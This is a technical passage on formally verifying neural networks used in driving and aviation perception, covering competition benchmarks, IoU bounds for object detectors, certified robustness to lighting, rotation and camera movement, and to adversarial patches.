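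To rule out overdetection, a verifier must show that, for every permitted image, each candidate either matches a real object or has confidence below the threshold. A detector with a thousand candidates has a thousand such conditions to check, most of them for candidates on empty road.

### The YOLO benchmark

VNN-COMP includes a benchmark based on YOLOv2, a detector from the YOLO (You Only Look Once) family, whose members predict all their boxes in one pass through the network. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and simplified the detector by replacing its backbone (the layers that extract features from the image) with a much smaller network.

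The input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values. The output is an array of 125 × 13 × 13 numbers. The 13 × 13 part is a grid laid over the image, so each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels. Each cell has five candidate boxes with 25 numbers each, of which four give the position, one gives the confidence and the other 20 are class scores. That makes 845 candidates and 21,125 outputs. (The overview table in the competition report lists between 1 and 308 inputs for this benchmark, apparently copied from the row for a benchmark on database systems.)

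Ladner and colleagues describe the property as requiring that at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold, whatever the perturbation. The 72 queries had an average time limit of five minutes.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 64 | 0 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 0 | 22 |
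| SuperSimple | 8 | 0 | 64 |

The other entries solved none. SuperSimple, which can't split, proved only eight properties, so most of these proofs probably need branch and bound. However, SuperSimple's lack of a graphics card may explain some of the gap.

A rate of 92% is high for a network with more than 20,000 outputs, and the benchmark's design partly explains it. The α,β-CROWN team trained the network on adversarial examples and added an ℓ1 penalty to the loss. Such a penalty usually pushes many weights towards zero. This tends to shrink the coefficients in CROWN's linear bound, so the bound falls less when the pixels change. The property is also easy to satisfy, because any one of several candidates near the object is enough. The competition report gives no ε for the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how large a perturbation the detector can withstand.

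The property sets no minimum IoU, so a box in the wrong part of the image could satisfy it. It also places no limit on extra boxes. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every cell of every image would pass every query about pedestrians, but its false detections would keep a car that relied on it from moving. And because the property covers only the raw outputs, NMS could still discard the one good box in favour of a more confident but badly placed one.

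No tool found a counterexample to any of the 72 properties. This is a good sign for the detector's robustness, but it also means that a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed, as with the vision transformers.

### Turning coordinate bounds into an overlap bound

A planner may use a box's position and size to judge where another car is, so a certificate should also cover the box's location. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for this. The method first uses auto_LiRPA to compute lower and upper bounds on each of the box's four coordinates, then turns these into a lower bound on the IoU.

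The work comes from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and its industrial example is a detector that locates the runway ahead of a landing aircraft. The runway images are synthetic, and each shows one runway, for which the network returns one bounding box. The method is not specific to aircraft, but the results cover only runways and handwritten digits, not roads.

The second step is harder than it looks. Suppose the true box is a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10), so its area is 100. Suppose also that the bounds from the first step place every edge of the predicted box within one pixel of the true edge, so the left and bottom edges lie between −1 and 1, and the right and top edges between 9 and 11.

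The simple way to bound the IoU is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each operation in the formula:

the predicted box is 8 to 12 pixels wide and high, so its area lies in [64, 144]

the intersection is 8 to 10 pixels wide and high, so its area lies in [64, 100]

the union is 100 plus the predicted area minus the intersection, so it lies in [64, 180]

the IoU is at least 64/180 = 0.36

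This bound is below the usual threshold of 0.5. It combines an intersection of 64, which requires the predicted box to shrink, with a predicted area of 144, which requires it to grow, and the box cannot do both at once. IBP combined incompatible extremes in the same way on the two-neuron network. The upper bound is even worse, at 100/64 = 1.56, although an IoU can never exceed 1.

Cohen and colleagues found a way to compute the exact range. They proved that the IoU never falls when one edge of the predicted box moves towards the matching true edge, wherever the other three edges are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every edge at one end of its interval. With four edges there are only 16 combinations to check. (If the limits allow the left edge to pass the right one, the box can collapse and the lowest IoU is 0.) Three of the combinations in the example are

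all edges one pixel inwards: 64/100 = 0.64

all edges one pixel outwards: 100/144 = 0.69

the whole box shifted one pixel up and one to the right: 81/119 = 0.68

The other combinations give values between 0.64 and 0.69, so the bound is 0.64 and the box is certified.

This second step is exact for the four intervals, but the intervals lose information about how the edges move together. If the network could shift the box but not resize it, the true minimum would be 0.68. The method would still return 0.64, because it includes shrunken boxes that the network never produces.

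### How much the first step matters

Cohen and colleagues tested both ways of bounding the IoU with three ways of bounding the coordinates: IBP, CROWN, and CROWN-IBP, a faster hybrid of the two. They used 40 images of digits on a black background and 40 images of a runway in Reykjavík. The table shows the percentage of boxes whose IoU provably stays at or above 0.5 throughout an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

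| Coordinate bounds | IoU bounds | Digits, ε = 0.0002 | Digits, ε = 0.0004 | Runways, ε = 0.0004 | Runways, ε = 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | interval arithmetic | 76.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | exact | 100 | 35.9 | 8.3 | 0 |
| CROWN | interval arithmetic | 97.4 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| CROWN | exact | 100 | 66.6 | 97.2 | 27.8 |

On the runway images at ε = 0.0004, the bounds on both the box coordinates and the IoU have to be tight. Replacing CROWN with CROWN-IBP lowers the share of certified boxes from 97.2% to 8.3%, and replacing the exact IoU range with interval arithmetic lowers it to 25.0%. Computing the exact range adds almost nothing to the running time, since bounding the coordinates takes far longer. Cohen and colleagues did not try alpha-CROWN or branch and bound, either of which might have certified more boxes.

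If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even ε = 0.0008 is only a fifth of a brightness step, so the only ordinary image file within this perturbation set is the original image. The certificates cover small errors that arise after the file has been read, such as those from rescaling the image, but not an attacker who changes a stored pixel by a single step.

The method did better on brightness changes, which add the same amount to every pixel. CROWN with the exact IoU range certified 94.4% of the runway boxes for a change of 0.004, which is about one full step, and 66.7% for a change of 0.008. A single number determines the whole perturbation, so the pixels can't vary independently and the perturbation set is far smaller than an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius.

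The detector's stability also depended on distance. Cohen and colleagues followed the bounds along one landing approach for a brightness change of 0.002. The detector was unstable when the aircraft was far away, and the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 in one image. The true boxes in their images cover between 70 and 706 pixels, so the smallest runway is about 8 by 9 pixels.

An error of a few pixels lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If every edge may be wrong by one pixel, the lowest IoU is 0.90 for a square of 40 pixels a side, 0.64 for one of 10 pixels, and 0.44 for one of 6 pixels. Even a correct box around a distant pedestrian covers few pixels, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 is much stricter for distant objects than for near ones. A certificate for road scenes might therefore need a threshold that depends on distance.

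A detector's output also feeds other software. In the landing system, a second network locates the runway's corners within the detected box. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with another group's proofs for such corner-finding networks. The detector was stable on every test image for noise up to 0.0002, but the second network was stable on every test image only up to 0.00000001, so the combined result holds only up to the smaller figure. They call this combination naive. One reason for caution is that the detector's certificate allows the box to move, so the second network may receive a slightly different crop of the image, which a proof about noise on a fixed crop does not cover.

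### Putting the overlap inside the network

Elboher and colleagues add layers to the end of the detector that compute z = I − τU, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that z is positive. The verifier can then work backwards from the overlap to the pixels without first reducing the box to four separate intervals. The new layers find the edges of the intersection using minima and maxima, which ReLUs can compute, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

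The areas are harder to handle because each is a width times a height, and both depend on the image, so the verifier has to bound a product of linear functions. The condition is linear, as Elboher and colleagues describe it, only once I and U are known. In the example with the 10-pixel square, the true minimum of z is 14, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only −26, so removing the division isn't enough. Linear bounds can be tighter than intervals here, but they still introduce errors that splitting ReLUs doesn't remove, so the completeness of α,β-CROWN on ReLU networks does not carry over automatically.

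For misclassification, the program treats the box and the class as two queries. It first attacks both, then tries to prove both with bounds alone, and finally runs the full search with a time limit that doubles after each unsuccessful round. The program declares the image unsafe if it finds a counterexample to either query, and safe only if it proves both.

Elboher and colleagues trained three detectors for digits, runways and German traffic signs, following the architecture that Cohen and colleagues used. Each detector returns exactly one box, so a box that misses the object is also a box around something else, and a misdetection is the same as an overdetection.

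The comparison between α,β-CROWN and the two-step method used 680 digit queries and 720 runway queries, with a threshold of 0.5 and a five-minute time limit. The table leaves out the two weakest versions of the two-step method.

| Method | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexamples | Runways: proved | Runways: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, interval arithmetic | 207 | 0 | 235 | 0 |
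| CROWN-IBP, exact IoU range | 240 | 0 | 263 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN on the extended network | 183 | 240 | 175 | 259 |

(The paper prints 135 instead of 175 for the runways, but 175 is the only number that fits both its total of 434 solved queries and the 720 queries in the other rows.)

Elboher and colleagues emphasise that α,β-CROWN solved about 70% more queries than the runner-up. All of that advantage comes from counterexamples, which the two-step method doesn't look for. Although α,β-CROWN is the stronger verifier, it proved fewer queries on both datasets, probably because the two-step method's exact IoU range avoids the loose bounds on products. A query with a counterexample can't also have a valid proof, so α,β-CROWN's counterexamples can be added to CROWN-IBP's proofs without double counting. This combination would have beaten both methods, with 480 solved digit queries instead of 423 and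 522 runway queries instead of 434.

The runway detector's mean IoU on unaltered images is 0.52, barely above the threshold. Some of the 259 counterexamples may therefore come from images on which the detector failed, or nearly failed, even without any perturbation.

The traffic sign detector is the closest to a driving task. Each of its images is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a single sign, so the network doesn't have to find the sign in a street scene. It classifies the sign correctly in 83.2% of images, and its mean IoU is 0.732. Elboher and colleagues varied the required IoU and counted results on 100 images.

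| Result | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples at ε = 0.01 | 4 | 28 | 58 |
| Verified at ε = 0.0001 | 100 | 84 | 55 |

In the second row, the drop from 100 to 55 under the stricter threshold probably comes mostly from the detector's inaccuracy rather than a lack of robustness. An ε of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a brightness step, and a change that small can hardly move a box. With a mean IoU of 0.732, many boxes probably miss the threshold of 0.7 on the original photograph, and no verifier could prove those images safe.

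The first row is more informative about attacks. At ε = 0.01, about two and a half steps, only four images have a known counterexample at the usual threshold, though this doesn't prove that the other 96 are safe.

### The distance to a car's detector

Parameter counts are a misleading way to compare these networks with larger detectors, because CROWN's errors grow with each layer they pass through. The runway detector has 16.9 million parameters, which is within the range of YOLOv8, a 2023 detector family that driving researchers often retrain for their own data. YOLOv8 comes in sizes from about 3 million to 68 million parameters. But about 16.8 million of the runway detector's parameters belong to a single fully connected layer that follows just three convolutional layers, while YOLOv8 has dozens of convolutional layers.

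Image size is a larger obstacle. The popular driving dataset nuScenes contains images from six cameras, each with a resolution of 1600 by 900 pixels. Each image has 4.32 million colour values, about 22 times as many as a runway image and over 500 times as many as an image in the YOLO benchmark.

This affects the backward pass because CROWN computes, for every output it bounds, a coefficient for each input value that can affect that output. The benchmark's detector has 21,125 outputs, which require up to 171 million coefficients, or about 0.7 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. The same number of outputs with one nuScenes image as input would require up to 91 billion coefficients and 365 gigabytes. A program can save memory by bounding the outputs in small groups, but it still has to compute all the coefficients, and branch and bound repeats much of this work for every subproblem.

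The proofs about box positions cover one object and one box, but a street scene may contain dozens of road users. Many driving detectors also return three-dimensional boxes that can point in any direction. The method of checking 16 combinations does not apply to rotated boxes because it relies on edges parallel to the sides of the image.

Shrinking the camera image would make verification require less computation, but it would remove the detail most needed for detection. Reducing a 1600-pixel-wide image to a width of 52 pixels shrinks a 60-pixel-tall pedestrian to a height of about two pixels.

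## Camera movement, lighting and scenes described by a few numbers

Nearly every pixel of a camera image darkens when the sun goes behind a cloud, and the whole view shifts when the car hits a bump. The small ℓ∞ balls of the earlier sections leave out both changes, and a ball large enough to include them would also contain countless images that no camera would take.

A few numbers, such as how many degrees the camera turns or how much darker the image gets, describe each camera movement or lighting change. The perturbation set can then contain only the images that result from varying those numbers.

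### Putting the change in front of the network

A change of size s produces the image g(s). For brightness, g(s) is the original image with s added to every pixel. The verifier treats f(g(s)) as one network whose only input is s, and tries to prove that the margin is positive for every s in the range.

Suppose two pixels start out equal, a brightness change adds the same s in [−1, 1] to both, and the margin is their difference plus 0.5. The pixels stay equal, so the margin is always 0.5. The enclosing box lets them vary independently, as IBP does with a neuron and its copy, so their difference can be anywhere in [−2, 2] and the margin can fall to −1.5. A verifier that uses the box therefore cannot certify this network, even though the brightness change has no effect on the margin.

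The two-neuron network benefits in the same way. If both inputs equal s, then z₁ = 2s + 1.5 and z₂ = 0. The second neuron, whose upper line caused all the remaining error in alpha-CROWN's bound, is no longer unstable. The bound becomes

f ≥ αz₁ + 1.4 ≥ 1.4 − 0.5α

CROWN's rule picks α = 1 and gives a lower bound of 0.9. Alpha-CROWN lowers α to 0 and gets a bound of 1.4, the exact minimum. Over the whole square, Alpha-CROWN's best bound was 0.15.

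For larger networks, compare what each perturbation set subtracts from CROWN's linear bound A·x₀ + b:

ℓ∞ ball of radius ε: ε times the sum of the |Aⱼ|

uniform brightness change of at most ε: ε times |the sum of the Aⱼ|

If an image has 2,700 values, half with coefficient 0.01 and half with −0.01, the ball loosens the bound by 27ε, while the brightness change does not loosen it at all. To get the tighter bound, the verifier has to continue the backward pass through g until it reaches s. IBP would compute a separate range for each pixel and so rebuild the box.

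A pixel can't get brighter than white or darker than black, so g also has to clip each value v to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLUs do this exactly, since the clipped value is ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). The brightness change is then a small ReLU network, which existing verifiers can handle without modification.

### Light and colour on traffic signs

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a general tool, Semantify-NN. It puts extra layers in front of a trained network to represent changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation, lightness and rotation. For a brightness change b and a contrast change c, a pixel x becomes (1 + c)x + b, clipped as above. Because x is known from the photograph, this expression is linear in b and c. Hue needs more ReLUs because the amounts of red, green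 and blue rise and fall in straight segments as hue moves around the colour wheel.

They tested the method on a traffic sign classifier with four fully connected layers of 256 neurons. For each of 200 images, they picked one wrong class at random and looked for the largest change that provably never makes the network output that class. The table gives the averages. Hue is in degrees around the colour wheel, while saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1. For the two box columns, they enclosed the changed images in a box of pixel values, using one ε for all pixels in the first column and a separate limit for each pixel in the second.

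| Change | Box, one ε | Box, separate limits | Extra layers | Extra layers, range split | Attack succeeds at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.9° | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

For hue, the extra layers and splitting increase the certified range by a factor of more than 150. This range comes within about 3% of the hue change at which a simple grid search finds a failure, so a tighter verifier could extend it very little. Splitting takes little computation here because a few pieces are enough.

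A hue shift of 120 degrees turns red into green, so this network seems to recognise signs mostly by their shapes and light and dark areas. But each certificate rules out only one of the 42 wrong classes, so the ranges that are safe against all of them can only be smaller. The lightness layer also changes the whole image equally, whereas a tree's shadow may cover half a sign.

### Rotation and the images in between

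Rotation is harder to certify because a pixel's value can jump from dark to light within a fraction of a degree as the edge of a letter sweeps across it. Two straight lines enclose the resulting curve of pixel value against angle very loosely. Without any splitting, Mohapatra and colleagues could certify the sign network for rotations of only 0.041 degrees on average.

Tighter linear bounds would help only up to a point. If a linear function of the pixels is positive at two images, it is also positive at every blend of the two. A single run of CROWN that certifies all rotations from 0 to 30 degrees therefore also certifies an equal blend of the upright and the tilted sign, which looks like a double exposure. The network may well misclassify that image, in which case no single run can succeed, even if the network classifies every real rotation correctly. The range then has to be split finely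 enough that the network also correctly classifies blends of the images within each part.

On digit and CIFAR-10 images, ordinary splitting needed around 40,000 pieces. To reduce the work, Mohapatra and colleagues cut each half-degree interval into 100 parts and computed every neuron's range on each part. They then merged each neuron's 100 ranges into one and drew a single set of lines for the whole interval, so the time-consuming matrix calculations happened once instead of 100 times.

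This raised the average certified rotation of the sign network to 31.5 degrees, close to the 33.4 degrees at which the grid search succeeded. The gap was much wider on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where the average certified rotation was 10.7 degrees and the grid search succeeded at 30.8 degrees.

Some changes, such as whole-pixel shifts, need no verifier because there are finitely many of them, as with the positions of a patch, and a program can run the network on every one. This took 0.39 seconds for the sign network, which tolerated shifts of about 2.8 pixels on average. Angles vary continuously, so a program can't test them all. A network that is correct at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees could still be wrong at an angle in between.

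### Moving the camera by a hair's width

Rotating a flat image corresponds to tilting the camera sideways. Other camera movements also change the perspective and reveal hidden surfaces. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP covers such movements for indoor robots. Its images, each 32 by 56 pixels, come from projecting dense, coloured point clouds of scanned rooms onto a virtual camera. The networks have four or six convolutional layers and sort the objects in these images into 20 classes. In each query, the camera moves along or turns about one axis.

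Ladner and colleagues report 2026 results in which α,β-CROWN verified 93 of the 100 queries, falsified 6 and left one unresolved. Two other tools did equally well, and several more came within a few queries, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best tools.

The movements are tiny, however. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A car at 100 km/h travels 0.00001 metres in less than half a millionth of a second. A rotation of 0.00025 degrees moves the line of sight by less than half a millimetre at a distance of 100 metres, or by 1/4000 of a pixel if the image spans 56 degrees from left to right.

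Covering larger ranges would take many such proofs side by side. Each proof about a turn covers 0.0005 degrees, counting both directions, so a one-degree range needs 2,000 proofs. A one-centimetre range of shifts needs 500. Covering every combination of the two would take a million proofs for a single photograph, and a camera on a moving car can shift along three axes and turn about three.

Part of the problem is the form of the queries. The designers computed the lowest and highest value of every pixel over the movement and gave the verifier the resulting 5,376-dimensional box, without the camera's position. As in the two-pixel example, the box contains many images that the camera can't produce.

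A proof for the box also covers the camera movement, provided that the box contains every projected image. A counterexample in the box may not match an image from any camera position, because it may combine pixel values from different positions. The six falsified queries therefore do not show that any camera movement fools the network.

### Flat signs seen from another position

To avoid the box, the verifier needs a formula that gives each pixel's value for every camera position. For flat objects, this formula can be derived from a homography, the map between two photographs of the same flat surface. A homography keeps straight lines straight but can turn a rectangle into a trapezium. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses these maps to verify networks against camera movement. Its intended applications include road signs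 and lane markings.

Take a camera that turns left or right by an angle ψ (its yaw). Let F be the focal length in pixels and d a pixel's horizontal distance from the centre of the image. After the turn, this pixel shows what was previously at the horizontal distance

F · tan(ψ + arctan(d/F))

With F = 100 and a turn of 5 degrees, the centre pixel takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels to the side. A pixel at d = 20 takes its value from d = 29.3, 9.3 pixels away. The shifts differ, so the image stretches as it moves. The source point usually lies between pixels, so the program blends the values of the four nearest pixels.

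Each pixel's value is now a curve that depends on ψ. It may run from black to white to grey as the edge of a sign passes. Durand and colleagues enclose the curve between a few straight segments from below and a few from above. To find a lower segment, they

1. compute the pixel's value at a number of sample angles,
2. fit a line to these samples that is as close to them as possible,
3. calculate how far the line could rise above the curve between the samples, and lower it by that amount.

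The third step makes the bound sound by using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose the line touches the curve at 0 degrees and is 0.02 below it at 1 degree, and the gap between them changes by at most 0.1 per degree. Then the line can be at most 0.04 above the curve anywhere in between. If the program also samples 0.5 degrees and the line is 0.01 below the curve there, this maximum drops to 0.02. The program keeps adding samples until the maximum is small enough.

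The method extends an earlier one by Ben Batten and colleagues that handles rotations and similar two-dimensional changes but not perspective. On 20-degree rotations of CIFAR-10 images, the new method reduced the area between the upper and lower bounds by 7%. On 5-degree rotations, it cut the time per image from 910 to 99 seconds, partly because it processes pixels in parallel.

Durand and colleagues modified VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed integer programming, to accept bounds that are linear in the camera's movement, then passed their bounds to it. They did not try α,β-CROWN. They used networks from VNN-COMP and 100 test images from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of images certified for turns of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to one metre.

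| Camera movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (turning up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The last three rows are less relevant to road signs than they look, because their formulas treat each photograph as if it were lying on a horizontal surface such as the road. When a camera moves sideways past an upright sign that faces it, the sign shifts across the image, but these formulas slant it instead.

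One of two possible explanations of the zeros for traffic signs is that the networks are brittle, as Durand and colleagues conclude. Other evidence supports this. These networks round weights or internal values to +1 or −1 to save memory and power, so a small change can flip a value from one to the other. In the 2026 competition, which tested them with ordinary ℓ∞ balls, no tool verified any of the 45 queries, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

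But failed proofs alone don't show that a network is brittle. VENUS ran out of time on 178 of the sign queries, with an average verification time of almost an hour and a half. Even when it finished, its answer covered the whole region between the segments around each pixel's curve, which includes images that no camera position produces. Confirming a failure would require rendering the view at the angle in question and running the network on it.

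Larger movements are much harder to certify. On digits, 76% of images were certifiably safe for turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10. Splitting the range would probably improve the figures for 5 and 10 degrees. Durand and colleagues also tested a network that reports whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. They certified 16% of its images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree. These results are poor, but the movements are thousands of times larger than those in MetaRoom's examples.

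When the camera turns, scenery comes into view that the original photograph does not contain, so the homography leaves a gap in the new image. Durand and colleagues usually fill this gap with black. On CIFAR-10 with turns of up to 2.5 degrees, filling it with a mirror image of the border instead raised the certified share from 34% to 42%, but it made no difference for traffic signs.

When the camera changes position, the method also requires that the scene is flat and that nothing passes in front of it. The scene can have any shape if the camera only turns, because near objects then do not shift relative to far ones. The method is therefore better suited to a loose mount that lets the camera turn slightly than to a car driving down a street.

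### Several moving objects and a control loop

In traffic, each vehicle moves separately, so no single map describes the whole image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build the image from separate objects. Each object has its own picture, its own movement, and a mask that gives the fraction m of each pixel that it covers. With one object in front of a background,

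pixel = (1 − m) · background + m · object

and further objects go on top in the same way. An existing program called DeepG computes linear bounds on each object's picture and mask. The formula multiplies the two, and a modified version of CROWN bounds these products and carries the result through the network.

To verify a whole control loop, they start from a range of states, such as a mechanical arm at an angle between 40 and 45 degrees. They then bound the images the camera might record, the controller's possible actions, and the next state, in that order. Repeating these steps gives a region that contains every state the system can reach.

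Verifying such a loop requires bounds on the action that depend on the state. Suppose a car is at most 0.1 metres from the centre of its lane, and a verifier proves that the steering network corrects half of any offset, give or take 0.02 metres. After one step the car is within 0.07 metres of the centre, and after two it is within 0.055 metres. If the verifier kept only the range of possible corrections, from −0.07 to 0.07 metres, it would have to include the case where a car at 0.1 metres steers outwards to 0.17 metres. The bound would grow with every step, even though the real car returns towards the centre.

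Estornell and colleagues tested three standard control problems: a cart balancing a pole, a pendulum and a two-part swinging arm. Each controller was a six-layer network that took colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The regions stayed informative for several time steps but grew looser, especially for the second part of the arm. They were also looser for the largest images, but each image size had its own controller, so the controllers' behaviour may explain some of the difference.

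At full size, bounding the images for one step took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum and 26.2 seconds for the arm. At the arm's rate, one second of video with 30 frames would take 13 minutes, even though the scene has only two moving parts and a plain background. The method also needs an exact description of the scene's objects and of how the system moves, which is available in a simulator but not on a real street.

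### Images from a generator

Where no formula exists, a second neural network can draw the images. The cGAN benchmark in VNN-COMP does this for a car with another vehicle ahead. In a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), a generator learns to draw images to the user's specifications, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The benchmark's generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and returns an image 32 or 64 pixels on a side. The discriminator uses the image to estimate that distance.

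In each query, the five numbers can vary within small ranges, and the estimated distance must stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance. α,β-CROWN verified 8 of the 21 queries, falsified 12 and left one unresolved. Unlike in MetaRoom, every counterexample is real for the combined network, because the verifier works directly with the five inputs.

However, a counterexample doesn't show which network made the error. The generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place, or the discriminator may have misjudged a correct image. The benchmark also doesn't include a network that would brake or steer. The results show only how consistent the two networks are with each other.

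A related benchmark, LinearizeNN, does include a controller. It puts a generator in front of a network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway, a task much like keeping a car in its lane. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers describing the surroundings. Tools must prove or disprove that the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula. α,β-CROWN and eight other tools each verified 59 of the 60 queries and falsified the remaining one. SuperSimple, which cannot split, verified only 14.

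### Whether the image model is right

A certificate of this kind covers the images that g produces, so it applies to a real camera only as far as g matches what the camera records. Arithmetic on brightness values is exact for an existing photograph, though real changes of light are rarely uniform. A homography is exact for a flat surface and a lens without distortion. A generator has no such guarantee, and Estornell and colleagues warn that verification based on learned image models may miss real observations. If a generator never produces images of motorcycles, a proof that the car brakes for every generated image does not cover motorcycles. Rendered fog and night scenes may also differ from what a camera records.

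Even a perfect geometric formula leaves out sensor noise. As s varies, g(s) traces a curve through a space with thousands of dimensions, and a real photograph almost never lies exactly on it. One remedy is to let each pixel differ from g(s) by up to a small ε, which lowers CROWN's bound by at most ε times the sum of the |Aⱼ|. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the difference can then vary between −0.2 and 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.3 and the proof still holds.

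To choose ε, engineers could photograph signs from measured positions and compare the photographs with the formula's predictions. A finite set of photographs can't prove that the error never exceeds ε, but it would provide some evidence. Edges are the difficulty, because if the formula misplaces the border between a black letter and a white background by half a pixel, the values there are wrong by about half the brightness scale. An ε that large, applied to every pixel, would make the perturbation set far too big to certify any of the networks in this section.

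## Patches and stickers

In a patch attack, the attacker changes only a small region of the image but can use any colours there. The attacker needs no access to the car, because the patch could be a sticker on a stop sign, a printed sheet on the back of a lorry or a painted square on the road. An ℓ∞ attack such as DERAIL changes pixels all over the image, so its attacker would have to alter everything in the camera's view or break into the system, as Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*.

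### A patch on the road

*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) measures the effect of a patch on LaneNet, a network that marks the lane-line pixels in a road image. The images are 512 by 288 pixels and come from a camera at the front of a vehicle. The attacker chooses where fake lane lines should appear and uses PGD to make LaneNet mark them there. The patch is a 100 by 100 pixel square, centred on a point of a fake line, and covers 6.8% of the image. A second attacker can instead change every pixel, but by no more than 8/255.

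Xu, Ju and Wagner scored the attacks by the IoU between the lines LaneNet marked and the lines the attacker wanted. The ℓ∞ attack averaged 0.720, erasing the real lines and drawing the fake ones in their place. The patch averaged only 0.205 because it changed the detected lines only near itself. However, the score measures control over the whole scene, and an attacker may need to bend only one line. In their examples, the patch does bend a line, enough in their view to make a vehicle misbehave, though they did not simulate the steering.

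### Why no ℓ∞ ball will do

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A patch can turn any pixel it covers black or white, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more away from the pixel's original value. An ℓ∞ ball around the original image that contains every patched image must therefore have a radius of at least 0.5.

But a ball of that radius around any photograph also contains the uniform grey image in which every value is 0.5. The balls around a stop sign and a give-way sign therefore both contain it. The network assigns that image only one label, so it can't be robust on both balls. A tighter verifier would not help, because at least one of the two robustness properties is false.

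### One box per location

If the location of the patch is fixed, the permitted images form a much smaller box, in which every pixel under the patch runs from 0 to 1 and every other pixel keeps its original value. CROWN and alpha-CROWN accept any box, so they can bound the margin for that location. Proofs for all possible locations together cover a patch anywhere in the image.

The last step of CROWN's backward pass minimises a linear function with a coefficient Aⱼ for each pixel value. Only the values in the patch P can now lower it, and the bound drops by

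the sum over j in P of max( Aⱼx₀ⱼ, −Aⱼ(1 − x₀ⱼ) )

For example, an image might have 2,700 values, all equal to 0.5, and a linear lower bound with coefficients of 0.01 or −0.01. A colour patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 75 of these values and lowers the bound by 0.375, while an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lowers it by 0.85. In a real network the coefficients would differ between the two cases, because large changes under the patch make more of the neurons that depend on those pixels unstable.

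Convolutional networks limit this effect in their early layers. If each neuron in the first layer takes input from 3 by 3 pixels, a 5-by-5 patch affects neurons at 49 of the 900 positions in a 30-by-30 image. Neurons at the other positions keep constant values and need no lines. The affected region grows with each layer, to 81 positions in a second layer of the same kind and 121 in a third.

The two-neuron network shows the gain from fixing the location. Treat x₁ and x₂ as two pixels, both originally 0, and let the patch cover one of them. If it covers x₁, then x₂ stays at 0, z₁ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and z₂ lies between −1 and 1. The first neuron is now always on, and the upper line for the second is 0.5z₂ + 0.5, so

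f ≥ (x₁ + 1.5) − (0.5x₁ + 0.5) + 1.4 = 0.5x₁ + 2.4 ≥ 1.9

If the patch covers x₂ instead, the same steps give f ≥ 1.5x₂ + 2.4 ≥ 0.9. Both bounds are exact, so ordinary CROWN certifies the network against the patch with two queries. On the full square, where both pixels could change at once, CROWN's bound was −0.1.

### Counting the queries

A w by h pixel patch fits into a W by H pixel image at (W − w + 1)(H − h + 1) locations. The table gives this count for LaneNet and for the image sizes in *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a paper on a physical patch attack against traffic sign recognition. Most of the sign classifiers in that paper take 32 by 32 pixel images, and the two detectors take 416 by 416. The patch sizes for the classifier and the detector are only examples.

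| Network | Image | Patch | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign classifier | 32 × 32 | 5 × 5 | 784 |
| LaneNet | 512 × 288 | 100 × 100 | 78,057 |
| Sign detector | 416 × 416 | 40 × 40 | 142,129 |

With 784 patch locations and 42 margins to bound at each, verifying the sign classifier on one small photograph takes 32,928 bounds. At one second per location, a single LaneNet frame would take almost 22 hours. Two patches require far more computation because the verifier must cover every pair of locations, which means 306,936 pairs for the same photograph.

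The pixels in a 5-by-5 square can take any value, so a proof for that square also covers any round, tilted or smaller sticker that fits inside it.

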